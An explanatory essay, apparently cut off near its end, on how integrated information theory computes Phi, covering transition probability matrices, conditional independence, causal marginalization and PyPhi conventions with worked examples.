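# Background conditions and transition probability matrices in computing Phi for physical systems

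## What integrated information theory measures and what it must be told

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues. Its proponents list properties that they take every experience to have, such as being unitary and being specific, and ask what a physical system would have to be like to have matching properties. They answer that a set of physical parts can be the basis of an experience only if the parts, taken as a whole, constrain their own past and future states. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version, in which an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects. The number Φ (the Greek capital phi) measures this structure and, according to the theory, is the quantity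 of consciousness present.

The claim covers any physical system, not only brains. Albantakis and colleagues infer, for instance, that typical computer architectures are unsuited to consciousness, however closely their behaviour resembles ours, because consciousness depends on the hardware's causal structure.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well-defined for real physical systems. This seems to me a more serious objection to IIT than two others, because it doesn't rest on intuitions about which things are conscious. Some critics object that IIT implies panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists more or less everywhere in matter. Others cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2014 argument that a grid of logic gates, all of them inactive, has a Φ that grows without limit as the grid grows. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues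 are on the whole sympathetic to IIT and think both of these objections are weaker than they look.

### Three units and a table

A simple example has three connected devices, A, B and C, each either on or off. All three change state together at regular intervals, and the probability that a device comes on depends on the previous states of the devices that feed into it. In IIT, each device is a unit, an element with a finite set of states that someone can set and observe. A state is a full list of what the units are doing (for example, A off, B on, C on), and an update is the step from one state to the next. The universe is the set of all units in the causal model, here A, B and C. If we ask whether A and B form a conscious system by themselves, A and B are the candidate system and C is a background unit.

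Albantakis and colleagues analyze a trio of this kind in that state. They determine which units belong together using a second number, system integrated information (φs, or "small phi"), which measures how much of a system's causal power over itself disappears when the system is cut at its weakest point. The pair AB has a φs of 0.17, the full trio 0.13, and A alone 0.04. AB has a higher φs than every set of units that overlaps with it, so AB counts as one system (a "complex") and the trio does not.

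One calculates Φ only after using φs to determine the system's borders. For every subset of the chosen units, one looks for the cause and the effect that the subset specifies within the system. Such a link is called a distinction in IIT. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap form relations. Each distinction and each relation has its own value of integrated information, and Φ is the sum of these values.

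Systems with the same φs can have very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compared three deterministic circuits of three units each, all of which count eight inputs and then switch on an output. Two of the circuits have a φs of 2 ibits (IIT's unit of information), but one has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the other 3.64. The third circuit, in which unit A feeds B and C but gets nothing back, has a φs of zero and splits into three tiny systems.

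The whole calculation runs on four inputs:

- a set of units
- the state they are in now
- a transition probability matrix (TPM)
- a rule for treating whatever lies outside the candidate system

The TPM is a table with one row for each state the units could be put into, and each row lists the probabilities of all possible next states. Three on-off units have eight states, so their table has eight rows and eight columns. The formulas assume that, given the present state, the units' next states are statistically independent. The units' physical properties, including what they are made of, affect the calculation only through the probabilities in the table.

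The rule for the outside is necessary because C affects what A and B do next. There is no table for the pair alone until somebody decides how to treat C. Albantakis and colleagues have a rule, but they list the proper treatment of background conditions among the choices still open.

### From the table to φs

Let s be the current state of the candidate system and x a state that it might be in next. The intrinsic effect information of s about x is

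ii_e(s, x) = p(x | s) × log2 [ p(x | s) / p(x) ]

The probability p(x | s) comes from the table: it is the chance that x follows when somebody sets the system to s. The plain p(x) is the average of that chance over all N states in which the system could start, each with the same weight:

p(x) = (1/N) × Σ p(x | r), summed over every possible state r

The logarithm, which IIT's proponents call informativeness, measures how far being in s raises the probability of x above its average. The factor in front of it, selectivity, measures how far the system's power is concentrated on x rather than spread over other states. One computes the product for every x and keeps the largest value. The x that gives this value is the effect state that the system "specifies".

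*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives examples small enough to check by hand. In a system of four deterministic units, the current state leads with certainty to one next state, and no other state leads there. So p(x | s) is 1, p(x) is 1/16, and the effect information is log2 16, or 4 ibits. In a second version, one unit is noisy and goes the expected way with probability 0.6. The effect information drops to just under 2 ibits, mostly because the logarithm is now multiplied by 0.6 instead of 1.

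Causes take an extra step. The table runs forward in time, and the question about causes runs backward: given that the system is in s now, how likely is it that it was in y before? Bayes' rule converts one kind of probability into the other, but it needs a prior, a probability for each past state before anyone takes the present into account. IIT gives every past state the same prior. The equal priors then cancel, which leaves

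p(y | s) = p(s | y) / Σ p(s | r), summed over every possible state r

and the intrinsic cause information is

ii_c(s, y) = p(y | s) × log2 [ p(s | y) / p(s) ]

where p(s) is again an equally weighted average. Only the factor in front looks backward. The logarithm still uses forward probabilities from the table. When Marshall and colleagues give two of their four units the same input-output function, two different past states could have produced the present one. Each has a backward probability of 1/2, p(s) rises to 1/8, and the cause information is 1/2 × log2 8, or 1.5 ibits.

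For φs one keeps the cause state and the effect state already found and changes the comparison. Divide the system into parts, cut connections into or out of those parts, put noise in place of the cut connections, and see how probable the effect state is now:

φ_e = p(x | s) × log2 [ p(x | s) / p_cut(x | s) ]

The cause side has a matching formula. Negative values count as zero, and the smaller of the cause and effect values is the integrated information for that partition. One repeats this calculation for every permitted partition of the system. The weakest partition is the one with the smallest integrated information when divided by its maximum possible value, which equals the number of possible connections the partition severs. φs is the integrated information for that weakest partition, before the division.

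An example made up for this report shows the steps together. It has two units, A and B. A copies B's previous state with probability 0.9, and B copies A's with probability 0.8. Nothing exists outside the pair, and both units are currently on.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both stay on | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Average chance over the four starting states | (0.72 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.02) / 4 | 0.25 |
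| Effect information | 0.72 × log2 (0.72 / 0.25) | 1.10 ibits |
| Loss from cutting A's connection to B | 0.72 × log2 (0.72 / 0.45) | 0.49 ibits |
| Loss from cutting B's connection to A | 0.72 × log2 (0.72 / 0.40) | 0.61 ibits |
| Loss from cutting both | 0.72 × log2 (0.72 / 0.25) | 1.10 ibits, or 0.55 per connection |

The cause side happens to give the same figures, so the weakest partition is the cut from A to B, and φs is 0.49 ibits. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) adds a further condition to φs but keeps these formulas.

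### Why every state has the same weight

In IIT, p(x) gives every state the same weight in the average, whether the system occupies that state constantly or has never entered it. Elsewhere in information theory, p(x) is usually a frequency, the share of time that the system spends in x.

Integrated information theory weights a system's possible states equally, rather than by how often they occur, because of what Φ is meant to measure. If Φ is the quantity of an experience, it should be a property of the system and not vary with who is watching or for how long. The frequency of a state depends on the system's history, including whatever its surroundings happened to do to it. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) describes the uniform distribution as the one that assumes no knowledge from outside. Marshall and colleagues add that capturing a system's full causal power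 requires setting it to all its states equally often.

Suppose an outside device keeps switching on both units of the pair in the table, so that an observer finds them both on 97% of the time and in each of the other three states 1% of the time. Weighting by these frequencies raises the average chance of "both on" from 0.25 to about 0.70 and lowers the effect information from 1.10 ibits to about 0.03, even though the connections between A and B haven't changed.

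That is a good argument against frequencies but a weaker one for equal weights, which are undefined until someone has decided what the separate states are. Equal weights also require every row of the table to have definite contents, even the rows for states that the system never visits, because every row enters the average.

### Having a value and being computable

Albantakis and colleagues assume that the system updates in discrete steps, has finitely many states, and is completely described, which gives them a table of transition probabilities covering every state. This is harmless for a model on paper, because whoever writes the model also writes the table. But a physical object may have no such table, or more than one. This problem is separate from whether anyone could fill in the table and finish the calculation.

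A quantity that nobody can measure in practice is easy to confuse with one that hasn't been fully specified. There is presumably a definite number of fish in the Atlantic at noon today, even though nobody can count them. But there are several roads from Paris to Lyon, so surveying can't determine the length of "the road" until someone chooses one.

There is little dispute about computability. Albantakis and colleagues state that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units, because the numbers of candidate systems, partitions, distinctions and relations all grow explosively. One of their six-unit networks has more than 1.5 million relations. This practical limit is not the subject here, and it is no objection to the theory's central claim, since consciousness could be identical to a quantity that nobody will ever calculate.

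Consciousness could hardly be identical to a quantity that has no value. Barrett and colleagues argue separately that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system and that the formulas do not give a definite answer for such systems. Their main reason for the second claim is that the formulas require the probability of the next state given the present state alone, which many descriptions of real systems do not fix. Albantakis and colleagues themselves list a possible conflict between discrete, finite units and current physics among the ways IIT might turn out to be wrong.

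Researchers have had some success in telling conscious from unconscious patients with the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. Some describe measures like this as approximations to Φ. Barrett and colleagues reply that one quantity can approximate another only if both are well-defined and the gap between them has a known limit. If they are right that Φ is undefined for the brain, the index is at best a proxy, and faster computers would not make it an approximation.

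## How a transition probability matrix is built

Researchers can build a transition probability matrix by experimenting on the system or by writing a model of it. IIT defines the matrix's entries in terms of the experiment, but its proponents mostly use models because the experiment quickly becomes too long as the system grows.

### Setting the units and recording what follows

For a system of two on-off units, A and B, an experimenter turns both on, lets the system update once without further interference, and records the resulting state. The experimenter repeats this many times and divides the count for each outcome by the number of trials. If both units are on after 810 of 1,000 trials, the entry for going from "both on" to "both on" is 0.81. The counts for the other three outcomes give the rest of that row. Repeating the procedure from each of the other three starting states completes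 the matrix.

Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) describe this procedure in *PyPhi*, their paper on the software package of the same name, which carries out IIT's calculations. One trial per starting state is enough if the units are deterministic, but the entries remain estimates if the units are noisy. With 1,000 trials, the standard error on a probability of 0.9 is about 0.01. Pooling the trials also assumes that the same probabilities hold at every update. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, list this among IIT's assumptions, along with the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one.

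In notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, p(x | do(u)) is the probability of x after someone sets the units to state u from outside. This can differ from p(x | u), the probability of x when the units happen to be in u. Marshall et al. and Albantakis et al. both define the matrix with do(u).

A circuit made up for this report shows why the matrix has to be built by setting the units' states and not just by observing them. Unit C switches on and off at random. A and D both copy C, and B copies D one update later. A has no connection to B. In observations of A and B alone, B always comes on at the update after A is on, which suggests a matrix entry of 1. If A is forced on, B comes on only half the time, because B copies D, and D still copies the random unit C.

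Albantakis and colleagues assume a complete description of the system, in which the two kinds of probability agree. With C and D in the model, D's state accounts for everything B does, and A's state adds nothing to the prediction. But someone who only observes the system still can't fill eight of the sixteen rows, because A and D always match and those rows require them to differ. An experimenter can fill them by setting A and D to different states, provided the hardware allows it.

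Krohn and Ostwald grant that intervening has this advantage but propose giving it up. Their main reason is that they want to apply IIT to brain recordings, where the variables are continuous and an experimenter would have to set infinitely many states. They also object that the interventions require adding imaginary "virtual" units to keep the parts of a system independent. They would instead fit a probabilistic model to the recordings and calculate everything from the joint distribution of two successive states, weighting all the earlier states equally.

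I doubt that this removes the need for the missing rows. Equal weights count states that never occur in the recordings as much as those that do, so the rows for those states still need probabilities. A fitted model can supply them, but only by extrapolating from the states that did occur. Mayner and colleagues raise a related concern, that a table estimated from observed time series, such as EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, may not satisfy the formulas' assumptions. They say users should check this before running the software.

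### Writing a table for each unit and multiplying

For a brain, the experiment would take far too long. A modeller instead takes each unit in turn and lists the possible states of its inputs, with the probability that the unit comes on after each state. Together, these unit tables determine the table for the whole system.

Suppose the tables for A and B each give a 0.9 probability that the unit will be on after both units were on. The probability that both will be on is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The probability that only A will be on is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the probability for only B is the same. The probability that both will be off is the remaining 0.01. These four probabilities complete the matrix row for the state in which both units were on, without anyone running a trial.

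The pair in the earlier φs example, where A copies B with probability 0.9 and B copies A with probability 0.8, gives this matrix:

| State now | A on next | B on next | Both off | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Only A on | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Only B on | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
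| Both on | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The second and third columns come from the unit tables. The last four columns are the transition probability matrix, and each entry is a product of two numbers. The "both on" column contains the four probabilities whose average, 0.25, was used to calculate the effect information.

Modellers often use a formula in place of a handwritten unit table. A common choice for neurons is an S-shaped curve,

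p(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × input))

where "input" is the weighted sum of the states of the units that feed in and k sets how steep the curve is. The trio that Albantakis and colleagues analyze works this way, with k equal to 4, and at that steepness an input of 0.55 gives a probability of 0.90. *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* (2019) uses kinetic Ising models, which follow a similar rule and come from the physics of magnets, to study much larger networks.

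IIT's proponents call a modelled table interventional even though nobody has intervened on the system. They do so because each entry in A's table gives what A would do if somebody set its inputs to a certain state, rather than how often those inputs occur. The modelled matrix therefore contains the numbers that a full round of experiments would produce on a system that behaved exactly like the model. One can test whether the real system behaves like the model by perturbing it in some of its states and comparing the results with the matrix. If they disagree, the modeller has to change the model.

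The same proponents describe both kinds of table as approximations to the true transition probabilities, because experiments on noisy systems have limited precision and a model's accuracy depends on its assumptions. Albantakis and colleagues add that in practice a causal model will be neither complete nor built from the smallest units that could be manipulated. These caveats are reasonable, but they rest on the assumption that true probabilities exist, which Barrett and colleagues dispute for real physical systems.

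### Conditional independence

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 is legitimate only on one condition. Once we know the present state of all the units, learning what A does next must tell us nothing more about what B does next. This is conditional independence. For n units in present state u, with individual next states x₁ to xₙ, it reads

p(x₁, …, xₙ | do(u)) = p(x₁ | do(u)) × … × p(xₙ | do(u))

The condition does not limit how strongly units can influence each other. A and B in the table above depend heavily on one another, but the influence takes one update to arrive. Mayner and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that, in IIT, no unit affects another within the same time step. If two units' next states are still correlated given the whole present state, then either something acted instantaneously or the model is missing a common cause.

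The cuts in the φs calculation also depend on the factorization, because PyPhi makes a cut by editing unit tables. To cut the connection from A to B, it averages B's table over the states of A and multiplies the unit tables together again. In the example pair, B's probability of staying on falls from 0.8 to 0.5, A's remains 0.9, and the product is the 0.45 that appeared in the φs calculation. If a matrix does not split into unit tables, there is no separate table for B that PyPhi could edit, and "the connection from A to B" has no obvious meaning.

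Conditional independence is therefore part of what counts as a system. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2020), which restates the previous version of IIT in more abstract mathematics, includes the requirement in its definition of a system. Under that definition, Φ is undefined, rather than zero, for an object with correlated noise, at least until someone describes the object differently. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which tries to connect IIT with the free energy principle, a theory of the brain, instead starts from any one-step table and assumes conditional independence only where it makes the results easier to interpret. That is a change to the theory, though, and IIT 4.0 keeps the requirement.

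Deterministic systems satisfy conditional independence trivially. If the present state determines each unit's next state, the probability of any given next state for a unit is 0 or 1, and so is any product of these probabilities. Knowing unit A's next state can't help predict unit B's, because B's was already certain. A logic circuit whose gates never malfunction therefore satisfies the condition however its gates are wired.

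### Gates that err together

Real gates sometimes err, and they often share a power supply. In another example made up for this report, two gates work perfectly except when the supply voltage dips, which happens at random in 1% of updates and makes both gates give the wrong output. Each gate therefore errs in 1% of updates. Multiplying the two unit tables gives a 0.01% chance that both err in the same update, but the true chance is 1%. The product also gives an almost 2% chance that exactly one gate errs, which never happens.

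The gap widens with the number of gates. If ten gates share the same supply, all ten are right in 99% of updates and all ten are wrong in the other 1%. Multiplying the unit tables gives a probability of about 90% that all are right and 10⁻²⁰ that all are wrong.

An experimenter who tallies each gate separately would miss the correlation between the gates' errors, because each tally is correct. The correlation shows up only in a record of the joint outcomes. In 1,000 trials from one starting state, the two gates would err together about ten times. If their errors were independent, the gates would err together about once in 10,000 trials.

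PyPhi's *Conditional Independence*, a page of the software's documentation, works through a smaller case. Two units keep their states when they match. When they differ, there is a 50% chance that both flip and a 50% chance that neither does. So from "only A on", the pair either stays there or moves to "only B on", with probability 0.5 each. Each unit therefore has a 50% chance of being on. Multiplying the units' separate probabilities gives each of the four states a probability of 0.25, including "both on" and "both off", which the pair cannot reach from "only A on".

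If the user gives PyPhi the full table of joint outcomes for this pair, it stops with an error because the matrix is not conditionally independent. This check is on by default, but users can turn it off. If the user supplies only each unit's own probability of being on, PyPhi raises no error, because those numbers don't include the correlation. It then treats the units as independent and uses the version with four entries of 0.25.

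Replacing one table with the other changes the results. In the state "only A on", the effect information is 0.5 ibits for the correlated pair and 0.25 for the independent version. A mistake about the noise in some states also changes the value for other states, even those whose rows are the same in both tables. In the state "both on", for example, the pair stays on with certainty in each table, yet the effect information falls from 2 ibits to about 1.42. This is because the independent version sometimes reaches "both on" from mixed states, which raises the average chance of that state from 0.25 to 0.375, and the formula uses this average for every row.

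The documentation also gives a remedy: find the missing common cause and make it a unit. In this case, a third unit C is added that is on or off with equal probability. When A and B differ, they flip if C is on and keep their states if C is off. The present state of all three units now determines the next states of A and B. C's next state is random but independent of theirs, so the three-unit matrix passes the check.

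One could treat the power supply in the same way, as a unit with the states "normal" and "low". This works if the voltage at the start of an update determines whether the gates err during it. A dip that begins halfway through the update isn't part of the present state, so the gates' errors stay correlated even given the voltage at the start. One must also be able to set and observe the new unit like any other. Adding it enlarges the universe, so the two gates, which had no background units before, now have one.

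### Three sizes of matrix

The full table, called the state-by-state form, needs 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ entries for n on-off units. Conditional independence allows a much smaller table, the state-by-node form, to hold the same information. It keeps the 2ⁿ rows but has one column per unit, which gives the probability that the unit will be on, so it needs only n × 2ⁿ entries. In the matrix above, the second and third columns are the state-by-node form and the last four are the state-by-state form.

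According to PyPhi's *Transition probability matrix conventions*, converting a matrix from state-by-state to state-by-node form can lose information. The only information lost is the correlation between the nodes' next states. If those next states are conditionally independent given the current state, each form can be rebuilt exactly from the other.

Local tables are even smaller, because a unit's table needs a row only for each state of its own inputs, and most units in a circuit take input from only a few others. If each of the n units has k inputs, the tables have n × 2ᵏ entries in total. A wiring diagram is also needed to show which units feed which. The last two rows here are examples made up for this report, and all the units are on-off.

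| System | State-by-state | State-by-node | Local tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair A and B, one input each | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 units, four inputs each | 1.1 trillion | 21 million | 320 |
| 117 gates, two inputs each | 2.8 × 10⁷⁰ | 1.9 × 10³⁷ | 468 |

Even a small circuit of 117 gates has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ joint states, which is too many to store a row for each. The 468 local entries are easy to store.

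The saving in measurement is just as large. Measuring all 1,048,576 states of the 20-unit system, with 1,000 trials per state at 10 milliseconds per trial, would take about 10.5 million seconds, or 121 days. Even then, 1,000 trials per state would be too few to estimate the more than one million probabilities in each row of the state-by-state matrix. The experimenter could estimate only one probability for each of the 20 units, and would have to calculate the row's entries by multiplying the unit probabilities. With local tables, each unit has 16 input states to test. At the same rate, testing one unit at a time would take 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

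The 53-minute figure applies only if the experimenter already knows the wiring. PyPhi counts A as an input to B if switching A changes B's probabilities in at least one state of the other units. Ruling A out therefore means checking every such state, and the 20-unit system has 524,288 of them for each possible connection. A might affect B in only one of those states, much as the last dial of a combination lock matters only when the others are right. For a manufactured circuit, the designer's diagram shows which units are connected, but a brain has no such diagram.

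Mayner and colleagues note that PyPhi can give inaccurate results if the user supplies an incorrect wiring diagram. If the user supplies none, the software assumes that any unit may affect any other, which slows the computation but avoids this error.

### What a set of local tables can specify

A matrix can thus be far too large to write down and still be fully specified. The entry connecting any present state of the 117 gates to any next state is the product of 117 numbers, one looked up for each gate. Anyone can compute any entry this way in a moment and will get the same answer, so the size of the matrix is no reason to think that Φ is undefined for the circuit. Calculating Φ also becomes impractical before the matrix becomes too large to write down. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit of their software at about 10 to 12 units, and the state-by-node matrix for 12 units has only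 49,152 entries.

Besides conditional independence, this argument also depends on each unit's table staying the same whatever anyone does to the other units, a condition that writers on causation call modularity. The matrix has a row for every combination of states, including many that nobody has tried. Those rows can be filled in from the local tables only if a gate responds to its two inputs in the same way whatever the other gates are doing.

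Chip designers work hard to make this true, and within the limits they set, it very nearly is. But the shared power supply can undermine it even without random noise. Suppose a gate gives the right output 99.9% of the time while most of its neighbours are idle, and forcing all its neighbours to switch at once lowers the voltage and reduces the figure to 95%. A table measured with the neighbours idle would be correct for those conditions but wrong for a large part of the matrix.

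Unlike the random dips, this sag depends on what the gates are doing. If their present state determines how far the voltage falls, the gates' remaining errors can still be independent, and the matrix can pass PyPhi's check. The problem is that a gate with two input wires may in effect have 117 inputs, since any gate on the chip can affect it through the supply. Its local table then has 1.7 × 10³⁵ rows instead of four. Nobody could measure a table that large, although an exact law for how the voltage sags and how the gate responds would still specify every row.

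## Causal marginalization, or replacing a unit with noise

Many steps of the calculation require the probabilities for some units without the influence of others, so even a complete matrix needs further preparation. To get a table for A and B alone from a matrix that also covers a third unit, W, one can either hold W in a single state or use causal marginalization, which replaces W with random noise.

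Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, describe the operation as making units causally inert. First take one unit that W feeds, say A, and average its probabilities over all the states W could be in, with the same weight for each. Do the same separately for B. Then multiply the results. If s is the state of the units that keep their influence, and W has N possible states w, each receiving unit i has the probability

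p(xᵢ | s) = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ | s, w), summed over every state w

and the joint probability is the product

p(x₁, …, xₙ | s) = p(x₁ | s) × … × p(xₙ | s)

Ordinary marginalization, the standard operation in probability theory, works in the opposite order. It multiplies first, within each state of W, and averages afterwards:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | s) = (1/N) × Σ [ p(x₁ | s, w) × … × p(xₙ | s, w) ]

For two receiving units, the two answers differ by a covariance, which measures how far the units' probabilities rise and fall together as W changes. If W feeds only one of the units, the covariance is zero and both operations give the same answer. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner and colleagues say that IIT's version differs "slightly" from the usual one. That is true of the steps, but the results can be very different.

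### The XOR pair

An XOR ("exclusive or") gate comes on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. In an example made up for this report, A's next state is B XOR W, and B's next state is A XOR W. The gates never err, so the states of all three units determine what A and B do next:

| Pair now | Next if W is off | Next if W is on |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | Both off | Both on |
| Only A on | Only B on | Only A on |
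| Only B on | Only A on | Only B on |
| Both on | Both on | Both off |

If a fair coin replaces W, ordinary marginalization keeps the two outcomes in each row and gives each a probability of 0.5. From "both on", the pair goes to "both on" or "both off", never to a state in which A and B differ.

Causal marginalization computes the probabilities for each unit separately. If B is on, A comes on when W is off and goes off when W is on, so A's chance of being on is 0.5. The chance is also 0.5 if B is off. B likewise has a 0.5 chance of being on, whether A is on or off. Multiplying the two units' probabilities gives every next state a probability of 0.25 from every starting state.

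With both units on now, the effect information about "both on" is as follows:

| | Ordinary marginalization | Causal marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "both on" next | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average chance over the four starting states | (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect information | 0.5 × log2 (0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 ibits | 0.25 × log2 (0.25 / 0.25) = 0 |

No other next state gives a higher value in either column. All 0.5 ibits come from the correlation between A and B, since each unit on its own is equally likely to be in either state in both versions.

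### Why IIT discards the correlation

One practical reason to average each unit separately is that ordinary marginalization breaks conditional independence, which the later cuts rely on. Multiplying the separate averages restores it automatically. This method is also convenient in software, because PyPhi has a function for marginalizing units out of a matrix, and averaging the rows of a state-by-node matrix already gives the unit-by-unit result.

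The other reason is to attribute effects to the right units. Albantakis and colleagues warn that input from one unit to several others can correlate them, and that one could mistake this correlation for an effect of the units under study.

The XOR pair is a hard case for this argument because the pair's present state affects the correlation. Whether A and B match now determines whether they will match at the next update. An experimenter who set A and B and left W to chance would never see an exception, so the pair itself looks very much like the cause of the correlation.

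In a second circuit, also made up for this report, A's next state is A XOR W and B's is B XOR W, so neither unit is connected to the other. Averaging over W in the ordinary way gives the same table as before, with the same 0.5 ibits. We therefore can't infer from the table that A and B influence each other. In both circuits, the regularity depends on W sending the same value to both gates.

*Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (2020) proposes a different measure for systems under an unknown outside influence. The measure keeps the correlation. It compares the system with the closest model in which no unit influences another but all may share a hidden cause, and it averages over that cause in the ordinary way. The second circuit is such a model and reproduces the XOR pair perfectly, so this measure is also zero for the pair.

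IIT does count the influence that passes through the XOR gates, but it attributes that influence to sets that include W. It assigns 1 ibit to A and W together because they determine B's next state, and 2 ibits to all three units together because they determine the next states of A and B.

Other accounts of the theory average differently. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* calls it natural to average jointly over several units, and notes that IIT 3.0, the previous version, instead multiplies the separate averages. *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) with Simple Maths* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a short introduction to the theory's formulas, does average jointly. Its formula gives the XOR pair a 0.5 chance of staying on, whereas IIT 4.0's gives 0.25. A program written from this introduction would therefore give different values of Φ for some systems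 than one written from IIT 4.0.

### Units outside the subset under study

IIT 4.0 uses causal marginalization at two points inside the candidate system. The first is after one has found the system's borders, when one looks for the cause and effect of each subset of its units. Suppose A, B and W all belong to the system and the subset is AB. Because W is outside the subset, IIT averages over W's states with equal weights, whatever state W is actually in. The calculation above is therefore the one IIT 4.0 prescribes for the effect of AB on its own next state, and the result is zero.

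Causes are handled similarly. For each unit in the subset, one computes the probability of its present state given an earlier state of some set of units, averaging over the earlier states of everything outside that set. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the subset's present state given the earlier state, and Bayes' rule converts this into the probability of the earlier state given the present one. When AB is both the subset and the possible cause, the result is again zero, compared with 0.5 ibits under ordinary marginalization.

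Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019) give a reason to average over W even when its actual state is known. In *What Caused What?*, which applies IIT's methods to the question of which event caused which, they argue that fixing a gate's other inputs hides what kind of gate it is. If one input of an XOR gate is fixed, the output depends completely on the other input, but if one averages over the first input, the second tells us nothing about the output. They think the average describes the gate better, because an XOR gate responds to whether its inputs differ and not to either input alone.

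Their examples also include an AND gate, which comes on when both inputs are on, and an XNOR gate, which comes on when its inputs match. These two gates differ only when both inputs are off. With one input fixed on, each gate copies the other input, so an input that is on has 1 ibit of effect information about either gate. If the other input is averaged over instead of fixed, an input that is on raises the AND gate's chance of coming on from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives 0.5 ibits, but leaves the XNOR gate's chance at 0.5, which gives zero.

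This is a good argument for averaging over W, but it doesn't determine how to combine the averages when W feeds two gates. Both operations in the XOR example average over W, so the argument applies equally to each.

### Connections that a partition cuts

The second use is in the cuts that determine φs. For a unit j, let X be the inputs that the partition cuts and y the present state of the units whose connections to j remain. Then

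p_cut(xⱼ | s) = (1/N) × Σ p(xⱼ | x′, y), summed over all N states x′ of the cut inputs

One repeats this for every unit and multiplies the results. The noise is applied to individual connections rather than whole units, so a unit can send its real state to one neighbour and noise to another.

The choice of noise affects the size of the loss. Suppose the XOR circuit is completed by making W's next state A XOR B, and all three units start on. All three then go off at the next update with certainty. If W's connections to A and B are cut and each is replaced with separate noise, A and B each go off with probability 0.5, so both go off with probability 0.25. W still goes off, because its own inputs are intact. The loss on the effect side is log2 (1 / 0.25), or 2 ibits. If a single coin flip replaced W on both connections, A and B would both go off with probability 0.5, and the loss would be 1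 ibit.

The gap can be much larger. When a partition cuts k on-off inputs to a unit, the average runs over 2ᵏ input states, one of which is the actual state. The unit's probability therefore can't fall below 1/2ᵏ of its original value, so the loss is at most k ibits. *Upper bounds for integrated information* includes a lemma to this effect. Because the probabilities of the receiving units are multiplied, their limits in ibits add up, and the total loss is at most one ibit per cut connection. IIT 4.0 divides each partition's loss by this maximum to find the weakest partition.

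If every unit that an on-off unit feeds received the same random value, the loss from cutting off that unit could never exceed 1 ibit, however many units it fed. With separate noise for each connection, the maximum for a unit that feeds 10,000 others rises to 10,000 ibits. The rule about noise therefore sets the scale of integrated information for highly branched systems.

The noise must also have some distribution. An earlier measure of causal strength by Janzing and colleagues also cuts connections, but it feeds each cut end with values at the frequencies observed in the running system. Suppose an OR gate, which turns on when at least one input is on, has input A on and input B off. Replacing A's input with noise that is equally likely to be on or off lowers the gate's chance of being on from 1 to 0.5, a loss of 1 ibit. If A is on 90% of the time in the running system, noise at that frequency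 lowers the chance only to 0.9, a loss of about 0.15 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues (2019) accept observed frequencies for a measure of expected strength, but reject them for a single event.

### One wire, two gates

In a real circuit, W's output may be a wire that branches to gates A and B. Apart from tiny delays and faults, both gates receive the same signal, so no setting of W can send "on" to A and "off" to B. Causal marginalization nevertheless calculates probabilities as if the gates received unrelated signals, so these probabilities may not describe anything physical.

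They do describe a circuit that an engineer could build by severing both branches and connecting each gate to its own random source. Starting from "both on", 1,000 trials of this XOR pair would give about 250 of each of the four next states. The original circuit, with one random W, would give about 500 trials with both on, 500 with both off, and none with only one on.

Each factor in the product can be measured on the original circuit. To find A's average, an experimenter can set W on in half of the trials and off in the other half, and record only A. The same trials give B's average if the experimenter records only B. Multiplying these averages, however, gives a result that the original circuit does not produce.

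Earlier versions of IIT made this explicit. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the 2014 paper that set out IIT 3.0, describes connections between parts as "injected" with independent noise. To do this, IIT 3.0 splits a unit that feeds two others into two "virtual elements", which can take different states at the same time. Krohn and Ostwald show that these elements are unnecessary, because the calculation always averages over them and multiplying the separate probabilities gives the same answer. This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't resolve the physical question, because the probabilities are still those of a circuit with two independent sources.

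Defenders of the operation can reply that it isolates causal power. Measuring how much a connection matters requires comparing the system with a version that lacks the connection, which is always a different machine. Biologists do the same when they disable a gene. For partitions, I think this answers the complaint that IIT evaluates a different machine. But it doesn't explain why the comparison machine should have two coins rather than one, and in the XOR circuit that choice doubles the loss.

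The reply is weaker for subsets. Asking what AB does within the system doesn't involve removing W's connections, yet the calculation treats W as if it sent unrelated signals to A and B. Albantakis and colleagues link the operation to their assumption that one can observe and manipulate units independently. That assumption covers W as a unit, but not obviously the two branches of its output wire.

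Replacing inputs with noise can also create causal constraints that the original system lacked. The *Magic Cuts* page of PyPhi's documentation, which uses the IIT 3.0 settings, gives an example with three connected units, A, B and C, that follow Rule 110 and are all off. In the intact system, ABC has no irreducible cause of its own, because whenever two units end up off, the third does too, so its state adds no information.

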